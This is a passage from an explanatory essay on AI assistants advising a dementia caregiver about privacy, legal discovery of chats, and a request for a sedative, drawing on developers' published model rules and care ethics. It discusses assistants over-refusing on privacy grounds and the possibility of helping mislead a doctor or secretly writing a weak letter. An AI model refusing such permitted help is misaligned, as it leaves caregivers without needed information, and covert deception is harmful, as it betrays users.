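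Ruth may also have a right to see or delete the data a company holds about her, but she can't use that right if she doesn't know the data exist. Under its policy for non-users, Anthropic accepts such requests but may ask for proof of identity, requires evidence that a representative is authorised, and can refuse on lawful grounds. The checks are sensible because without them Luis could obtain Ana's conversations by claiming to act for their mother.

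### Chats as evidence in court

Courts can require users and companies to hand over conversations. Under its privacy policies, OpenAI may keep data longer than usual if it receives a lawful subpoena, even after the user has deleted it.

American courts ruled on access to chatbot records in several cases in early 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could see documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude while preparing his defence. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave users little reason to expect confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan ruled that a self-represented plaintiff did not have to hand over ChatGPT material used to prepare the case. In the copyright litigation that news publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge upheld an order requiring the company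 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

None of these cases concerned a caregiver, but if Ana and Luis went to court over who should be Ruth's guardian, or over what Luis had done with her money, each side could probably ask for the other's relevant chats. Ana's admissions that she shouted at Ruth and locked her door could count against her. Disclosing the chats might help Ruth if nobody else had any evidence of how she was living, but it could also put her medical history into a court file because of a quarrel between her children.

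An assistant should therefore never tell Ana that a chat is confidential in the way a conversation with her lawyer is. If she already expects a lawsuit, it should not advise her to delete her history, because a court may treat that as destroying evidence. She should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

### When privacy becomes a reason to refuse

Declining to discuss anybody who isn't present would be much worse for Ruth than the disclosure, though it would avoid most of these problems. Suppose Ana asks whether a drug named in the letter could explain why her mother has been confused since Tuesday. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss another person's medical information, Ana may put the confusion down to dementia, and Ruth may go on taking a drug that is harming her.

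Some refusals are well intentioned. OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when it is available online. This is right when a stranger wants someone's home address, but applied crudely it would also stop a daughter from getting her mother's blood test explained. Chen and colleagues report that tests based on contextual integrity have found assistants both disclosing information they shouldn't and withholding information they could properly have shared. The review doesn't give an error rate for caregivers.

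Refusing also protects very little once Ana has pasted the letter, because the company already has it. The assistant protects Ruth's privacy better by answering the question with only the relevant parts of the letter and mentioning that Ana can leave out the hospital number next time. It should be more reluctant to infer new private facts. If Ana asks whether Luis's messages suggest that he is drinking again, a guess could reveal something he hasn't chosen to share, or it could be wrong. The assistant can instead help her ask him how he is.

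### Ways to share less

Leaving out names is easy but protects people less than it seems to. Ana's account is probably in her own name, so "my mother" identifies Ruth to the company almost as well as "Ruth" does. Leaving out names helps more if a reviewer sees the chat without the account details, or if the text ends up in training data. Removing addresses, dates of birth and hospital numbers is worthwhile because the assistant almost never needs them.

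A temporary chat protects Ruth's privacy more. In ChatGPT, it doesn't appear in the user's history and isn't used to train OpenAI's models, and OpenAI deletes it within 30 days unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep it. But the company still receives everything Ana writes, and she has to explain Ruth's condition again in each new chat. A temporary chat suits message (d), which needs one reply, better than it suits a long illness, because the assistant may give worse advice without a record of Ruth's allergy.

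For continuing care, separate memory for each person is probably the better choice. OpenAI intends its Health feature for the user's own records and recommends a separate account, or a project with its own memory, for anyone else's. Separate memory keeps Ruth's medicines out of answers about Ana's headaches, which is safer for both women. But it also creates a fuller, better organised file about Ruth. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a system that carefully tracks which facts belong to whom may hold more identifiable data. Ana should also turn off training, and delete the project when she no longer needs it.

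Christakis proposes that companies build a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive subjects, with no training or adverts, strict limits on storage, little human access, and encryption to back up the promises. No consumer chatbot in the comparison offered all of this. Sealed Mode would be the most useful of these measures because it wouldn't depend on a tired caregiver finding the right settings.

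Technical measures still don't give Ruth a say. Ana could ask for her assent, a willing agreement that doesn't require Ruth to weigh every consequence, as legal consent may. The rule for American clinicians is a good model because it gives a patient with capacity the chance to object before they talk to her family. Ana might say, "I sometimes ask a computer program about your tablets. The company can keep what I write. Do you mind?" Ruth may be happy for Ana to discuss her tablets but not her trips to the toilet, and Ana can respect that and still use the assistant.

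It is best to ask soon after a diagnosis, when the person can still say which subjects are off limits and perhaps write them down. Once she can no longer answer, her family will have to rely on what she allowed before, how private she used to be, and whether she seems upset when they discuss her with others. An earlier objection shouldn't stop Ana from asking an urgent question about a dangerous dose, though she could ask it without saying whose tablets they are. Luis can speak for himself, so Ana can ask him before she pastes in anything about his marriage.

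## Whose interests an assistant should serve when they conflict

In message (e), Ana asks for help persuading the doctor to prescribe Ruth a sedative so that Ana can sleep. Ana would get much of the benefit, while Ruth would bear the physical risk. Ruth can't give the assistant her side, and she may not be able to give it to the doctor either. If the assistant simply does what Ana asks, it may help to harm Ruth, but if it refuses, both women may go on losing sleep.

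### What a sedative could do to Ruth

Several kinds of drug can make a person with dementia sleepy, but most have serious drawbacks. The American Geriatrics Society publishes the Beers Criteria, a list of medicines that older people should generally avoid. In the 2023 edition, the society advises against giving people with dementia benzodiazepines (such as diazepam) or "Z-drugs" (such as zolpidem), because both can cause delirium, falls and fractures.

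Doctors have also used antipsychotics to calm people with dementia. The US Food and Drug Administration analysed 17 placebo-controlled trials, most lasting about ten weeks. About 4.5% of the people who took an antipsychotic died, compared with 2.6% of those who took a placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 53 people treated.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends in its 2018 dementia guideline that doctors first look for causes of distress such as pain or delirium. They should offer an antipsychotic only if the person may harm herself or others, or if agitation, hallucinations or delusions are causing her severe distress. A relative's need for sleep is not among these reasons. For sleep problems, NICE suggests a personal plan that includes daylight, exercise and activities.

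The benefits of sleeping pills in dementia are also uncertain. *Pharmacotherapies for sleep disturbances in dementia*, a Cochrane review (McCleery and Sharpley, 2020), found no randomised trials of benzodiazepines or Z-drugs for this purpose. In one trial of 30 people, a low dose of the sedating antidepressant trazodone added about 42 minutes of sleep a night. A doctor might still reasonably try a drug for Ruth, but the lock on her door would make a fall more dangerous.

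### What developers require and what they leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed rules for how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, then its other system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then the user's requests. Text that a user pastes in has no authority. If Luis had written "tell Ana to sell the house" in a message the user pasted in, the assistant should treat that as information about Luis.

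Ruth can't give the model instructions, but some rules still protect her. OpenAI tells its models to consider the plausible goals and preferences of third parties when interpreting a request. Under the root rules, models must refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour and should try to prevent imminent physical harm. A model may suggest how Ana could talk to Luis, but it must not message him on its own initiative or try to enforce law or morality.

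These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what the model can do. The summaries include no change to the rules on third parties, but both updates also included small edits that OpenAI didn't list.

The Model Spec would probably allow a model to write Ana's letter. It forbids tailored manipulation of people's political views but permits most other persuasion on request. By default, models shouldn't mislead third parties such as the doctor, but a user can override that default with an explicit instruction. If Ana told the model to invent an assault by Ruth, the honesty rule alone might not prevent it. The ban on illicit help probably would, because lying to obtain a prescription is a crime in many places. A truthful letter that left out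 the locked door would be much harder to rule out.

OpenAI also tells models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. The assistant can still ask Ana what wakes Ruth, since the answer affects what would help. The rule seems good for caregivers, who may stop confiding if a question feels like a test.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. Ana is a principal and Ruth is a third party. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

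When a user's wishes conflict with a third party's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues want Claude to do whatever is most beneficial. They compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect others. The comparison sets a lower standard than the instruction. A contractor who has met the code can ignore a neighbour's lost view, while someone seeking the most beneficial outcome would have to consider it. This difference could decide Ruth's case, because she may suffer real losses without anyone breaking the law.

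The factors that Askell and colleagues list for weighing harm don't settle message (e) either. Ruth is vulnerable and hasn't consented, and a broken hip may be irreversible, all of which favour caution. But the harm would affect one person, Ana could write the letter without help, and a doctor would make the final decision. Two careful readers could apply the same list and disagree about whether Claude should argue for the drug.

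| | What the developer requires | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refuse illicit help, try to prevent imminent physical harm, and don't contact people unasked | How far Ruth's likely preferences should affect the reading of Ana's request, and whether to mention them when nobody is in immediate danger |
| Anthropic | Don't deceive the people Claude is talking to, be open about declining any part of a task, and give basic safety information when life is at risk | How to weigh Ruth's possible harm against Ana's benefit, and how much her vulnerability and lack of consent should count |

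Anthropic's honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions. Claude therefore has to weigh the possible harm when deciding whether it may help Ana mislead a doctor.

Askell and colleagues also suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, because the model's answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Among 1,000 caregivers asking for a sedative for a parent, many would be desperate, some would have a parent in untreated pain, and a few would just want the parent quiet. A reply that explains the risks and helps the caregiver describe the nights accurately would suit nearly all of them. A letter written to overcome a doctor's doubts would do the most harm when those doubts were right.

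Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. Another problem, as Chen and colleagues point out, is that standard chat formats represent human input through a single "user" role, which leaves no separate place for the care recipient. Both companies let developers add instructions, so the maker of a caregiving app could partly make up for this by telling the model to consider the care recipient whenever a user asks about drugs, restraint or money.

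OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how AI is treating them so that they can question it. But publishing the rules does little for Ruth, who may not know an assistant is involved.

### Serving the caregiver within limits

On the caregiver-first view, the assistant works for Ana and stops only when helping her would seriously harm someone else. Of the three views, this is closest to what both developers have published, although Anthropic's instruction to seek the most beneficial outcome goes further.

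The case for it is that Ana has few people on her side. Ruth's doctor has duties to Ruth, and any home-care agency or social worker would focus on Ruth's safety. Ana needs someone who will start with her problem. She will also say more to an adviser she trusts. And an assistant that has never met Ruth is badly placed to overrule the daughter who looks after her every day.

But dividing loyalties this way is fair only if the other person has help too. In a divorce, each spouse can hire a lawyer, but Ruth has no assistant of her own, and her doctor may depend on Ana for most of what he knows about Ruth's nights. If an assistant makes Ana's account more persuasive, it weakens the check that was supposed to protect Ruth. The limits on harm also work better against crimes than against less obvious losses, such as a woman dozing through the afternoons she used to enjoy.

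A defender could reply that serving Ana well already includes concern for Ruth. Askell and colleagues distinguish what a user immediately asks for from the goals behind the request. Ana presumably wants her mother to be safe, and her own life would be harder if Ruth broke a hip, so warning Ana about falls is part of helping her. This is a good answer for most families, but it doesn't help care recipients whose caregivers are indifferent to them, and they need protection most.

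### Putting the person who can't object first

The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special responsibilities to people who are particularly vulnerable to our choices. These responsibilities don't depend on a promise or contract. A stranger who is the only person near a drowning child has a duty to help because the child depends on him.

Goodin was writing about people and institutions, so applying his argument to an assistant extends it, but it fits message (e) well. Ana can correct the assistant, ignore it or complain to the company, but Ruth can do none of these. On the care-recipient-first view, Ruth's serious interests should therefore take priority when Ana asks for help to use power over her, for example by drugging her, locking her in, spending her money or moving her out of her house.

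The priority doesn't apply to everyone who needs care. A man who uses a wheelchair and makes his own decisions can refuse a sleeping pill, so an assistant should tell his wife to ask him. But the priority can apply to someone with capacity, such as a woman who understands her situation but is afraid to object because her husband controls her food and telephone.

The most serious difficulty with taking Ruth's side is that the assistant would have to rely on her daughter's messages to work out what Ruth wants, while suspecting that those messages are biased. It might also scold caregivers so much that they stop using it. Askell and colleagues warn against both lecturing users and needlessly assuming bad intent.

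The assistant can put Ruth's interests first without treating Ana with suspicion. It can explain that it won't argue for a sedative whose main purpose is to let Ana sleep, but will help Ana ask why Ruth is waking and who could cover some nights. It shouldn't write a deliberately weak letter and pass it off as its best work. Askell and colleagues rule out that kind of deception, and Ana would have good reason to feel betrayed if she found out.

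This reply leaves a problem about fairness. If Ana's exhaustion matters only through its effect on Ruth, a daughter who threatens to stop caring has a stronger case for having her interests considered than one who will carry on however exhausted she becomes.

### Treating the two as a relationship

The ethics of care begins with the fact that people depend on one another. Joan Tronto, a political theorist, divides good care into four elements in *Moral Boundaries* (1993). Someone has to notice a need, take responsibility for it, meet it competently, and pay attention to how the person receiving care responds. If Ruth took a sedative, the last element would require Ana to check whether Ruth was rested the next day or too drowsy to eat breakfast.

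Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) focuses on what others owe the caregiver. Kittay, a philosopher, draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. She calls the care of people who can't meet their own basic needs "dependency work". Anyone who does this work must put another person's needs ahead of her own for much of the day, which leaves her at a disadvantage compared with people without such duties. Kittay argues that others must therefore support her. She names this principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

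Kittay's argument gives Ana a strong claim to sleep, but that claim is mainly on Luis and the wider community. It doesn't follow that Ruth must take a risky drug so that Ana can sleep. An assistant that followed Kittay would put less effort into persuading the doctor and more into getting someone else to cover Tuesday and Friday nights.

But talk of a relationship can hide a conflict. Ana may write "we're both exhausted" when Ruth is content to walk about at three in the morning. The relationship itself can also harm the care recipient, as it does for a woman whose husband has always frightened her. Tronto warns that dependence leaves people open to abuse, and that caregivers should attend to what the other person expresses instead of imagining what they themselves would want in that person's place. An assistant would have to rely on Ana's description of what Ruth expresses, so its account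 of the relationship may be mostly Ana's.

Tronto and Kittay don't discuss AI assistants in these books, but Goel and colleagues applied the ethics of care to AI in their RubRIX marking scheme. Chen and colleagues, without using this theory, argue for assistants that keep boundaries between the people involved, which would at least stop a model from treating "we" as one person.

### Whether relatives' own interests count

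John Hardwig's *What About the Family?* (1990) challenges the idea that medical decisions should serve only the patient. A relative can lose her job, her savings or her health because of a treatment decision, and Hardwig, a philosopher, sees no reason to ignore those losses just because she isn't the patient. He thinks the family should decide together, including every competent member whose life the decision will seriously affect. In a later paper on proxies with interests of their own (1993), he extends the argument to relatives who decide for a patient who can't, though neither paper is about AI.

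Hardwig is surely right that Ana's sleep matters morally. A rule that required her to ignore it would also be hard to follow, and might lead her to present her own need as Ruth's. Telling the doctor "I can't sleep, and I need help" would be more honest.

Jeffrey Blustein replied in *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking* (1993) that competent patients should keep the final say. A patient may have a duty to consider her family, but that duty doesn't give them the right to decide for her. Because illness can make it hard to resist relatives who want something different, the patient's right to decide needs protection. Blustein's argument concerns patients who have capacity. If Ruth lacks it for this decision, she needs protection at least as much, but someone else has to provide it.

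The Mental Capacity Act allows a compromise. Its best-interests checklist includes anything the person would probably have considered, and Ruth might well have considered her daughter's health. If she often said that she didn't want to wear Ana out, her own values give a reason to accept some inconvenience to her. But somebody has to know that Ruth was unselfish and how much she would have risked, rather than rely on a general belief that mothers are unselfish.

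Limiting one's help is also different from putting someone else at risk. Ana's interests can justify her refusing to do another night, even if Ruth would prefer her to any paid carer. They are a much weaker justification for giving Ruth a drug that might lead to a broken hip. Hardwig's equal weighing of interests tends to blur this distinction.

His argument gives little support to a decision that one relative reaches with an assistant, because he wants everyone affected to take part. Luis would have to join the discussion, and so would Ruth as far as she was able.

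### How professions handle divided loyalties

Lawyers first establish who the client is. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.14, which individual states adapt, a lawyer whose client has diminished capacity must keep as normal a relationship with her as possible. Relatives may join the discussion, but the lawyer must generally look to the client for decisions. If she faces substantial harm and can't protect herself, the lawyer may take protective steps, such as consulting people who can help her or, in some cases, asking a court to appoint a guardian.

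An assistant talking to Ana is closer to a lawyer who represents a guardian. Under the official commentary on Rule 1.14, a lawyer who knows that the guardian is acting against the interests of the person in her charge may have to prevent or correct the misconduct, even though lawyers owe their clients loyalty.

Social workers often serve several members of a family at once. The code of ethics of the US National Association of Social Workers requires them to tell everyone involved who the clients are and what they owe each person. If they expect a conflict, they must explain their role and try to reduce the conflict. A worker might tell Ana and Ruth at the first visit that she will listen to both of them but won't keep secret anything one says about danger to the other.

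English law treats the carer's needs separately from those of the person she cares for. Under the Care Act 2014, a council must assess an adult who appears to need care, and also a carer who appears to need support. The carer's assessment must cover whether she is able and willing to go on caring, and whether she works or wants to. The council may combine the two assessments only if both people agree, or if combining them is in the best interests of someone who can't agree. If Ruth would have substantial difficulty taking part and has no suitable person to support her, the council must arrange an independent advocate.

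| Professional practice | Could an assistant copy it? |
|---|---|
| Explaining whom the adviser works for | Yes, in a sentence |
| Considering each person's needs separately | Partly, but both sets of facts come from the caregiver |
| Asking whether the caregiver is willing to continue | Yes |
| Declining to help a guardian act against the person in her charge | Yes, if the caregiver reveals enough |
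| Judging capacity | No, this requires talking to the care recipient |
| Hearing the care recipient in private | No |
| Acting as an independent advocate | No, because the caregiver controls the conversation |

Separate assessments are probably the most useful model. An assistant could answer Ana in two parts, one about what she needs and one about what might be happening to Ruth. This would help Ana see that "I need to sleep" and "Mum needs a sedative" are different claims. The question about willingness also lets her admit that she can't do every night. But the assistant shouldn't call its notes on Ruth an assessment, because nobody has assessed her.

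### Answering Ana about the sedative

Under all three views, the assistant should take Ana's exhaustion seriously, tell her the main risks, suggest looking for the cause of Ruth's waking, and never invent symptoms. The views differ on what it should do if Ana wants to go further.

| | Caregiver first | Care recipient first | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request to the doctor | A sedative, if Ana still wants one after hearing the risks | A check on why Ruth wakes, with a drug only if it is likely to benefit her | Help with Ruth's sleep and with Ana's nights |
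| The locked door | Advise Ana to mention it, then respect her choice | Require it in any letter asking for a sedative | Mention it as a sign that both women need help |
| If Ana insists on the strongest case for the drug | Write it truthfully | Decline that part openly | Ask first who else could share the nights and how Ruth would feel |

The assistant could offer a letter that satisfies all three (the details of the nights are invented):

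> My mother gets up three or four times a night, and I haven't slept properly since September. I've been locking her bedroom door, which I know isn't safe. Could you check whether pain, an infection or one of her tablets is waking her? Would a sedative help her, and how likely is it to cause a fall or make her more confused? I can't go on doing every night alone. Who could help us?

The letter is still persuasive, because it will show the doctor how urgent the situation is. It also asks for a medical judgement about Ruth instead of arguing for a conclusion. The assistant should suggest that Ana ask the doctor to see Ruth in person, and that someone explain the choice to Ruth in simple words. Ana can write to Luis the same day about sharing the nights or paying for a night carer.

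Suppose Ana deletes the sentence about the lock because she is ashamed of it. The care-recipient-first view seems to give a better answer here than the caregiver-first view, which would leave the choice to Ana once she has heard the advice. The doctor can't judge whether a sedative is safe without knowing that Ruth might be drowsy behind a locked door, and Ruth can't supply that fact herself. The assistant should explain this to Ana and decline to polish a request for sedation that leaves out the lock. It can still help her ask for a night carer, and it can offer to word the admission as a request for help.

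A harder disagreement remains if the doctor has found no treatable cause, daylight and exercise haven't worked, and no night carer is available. Suppose giving Ruth a low dose of some drug would let Ana sleep for five hours, but would do nothing for Ruth and slightly raise her risk of falling. Ana will go on caring for Ruth either way. On the caregiver-first view, the assistant should help Ana ask for the drug. Hardwig would count Ana's sleep directly and might accept the risk. On the care-recipient-first view, the assistant should refuse, because Ruth gains nothing. On Kittay's view, it should send Ana back to Luis and the council, which is right but may not get her any sleep this week.

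Evidence that Ruth would have accepted such a risk for her daughter's sake would do much to justify the drug. Without it, Ana would be more justified in giving up the night care than in sedating her mother. But if she gives it up and nobody replaces her, Ruth may have to move to the care home she always said she would refuse, and she might have preferred the drug to moving.
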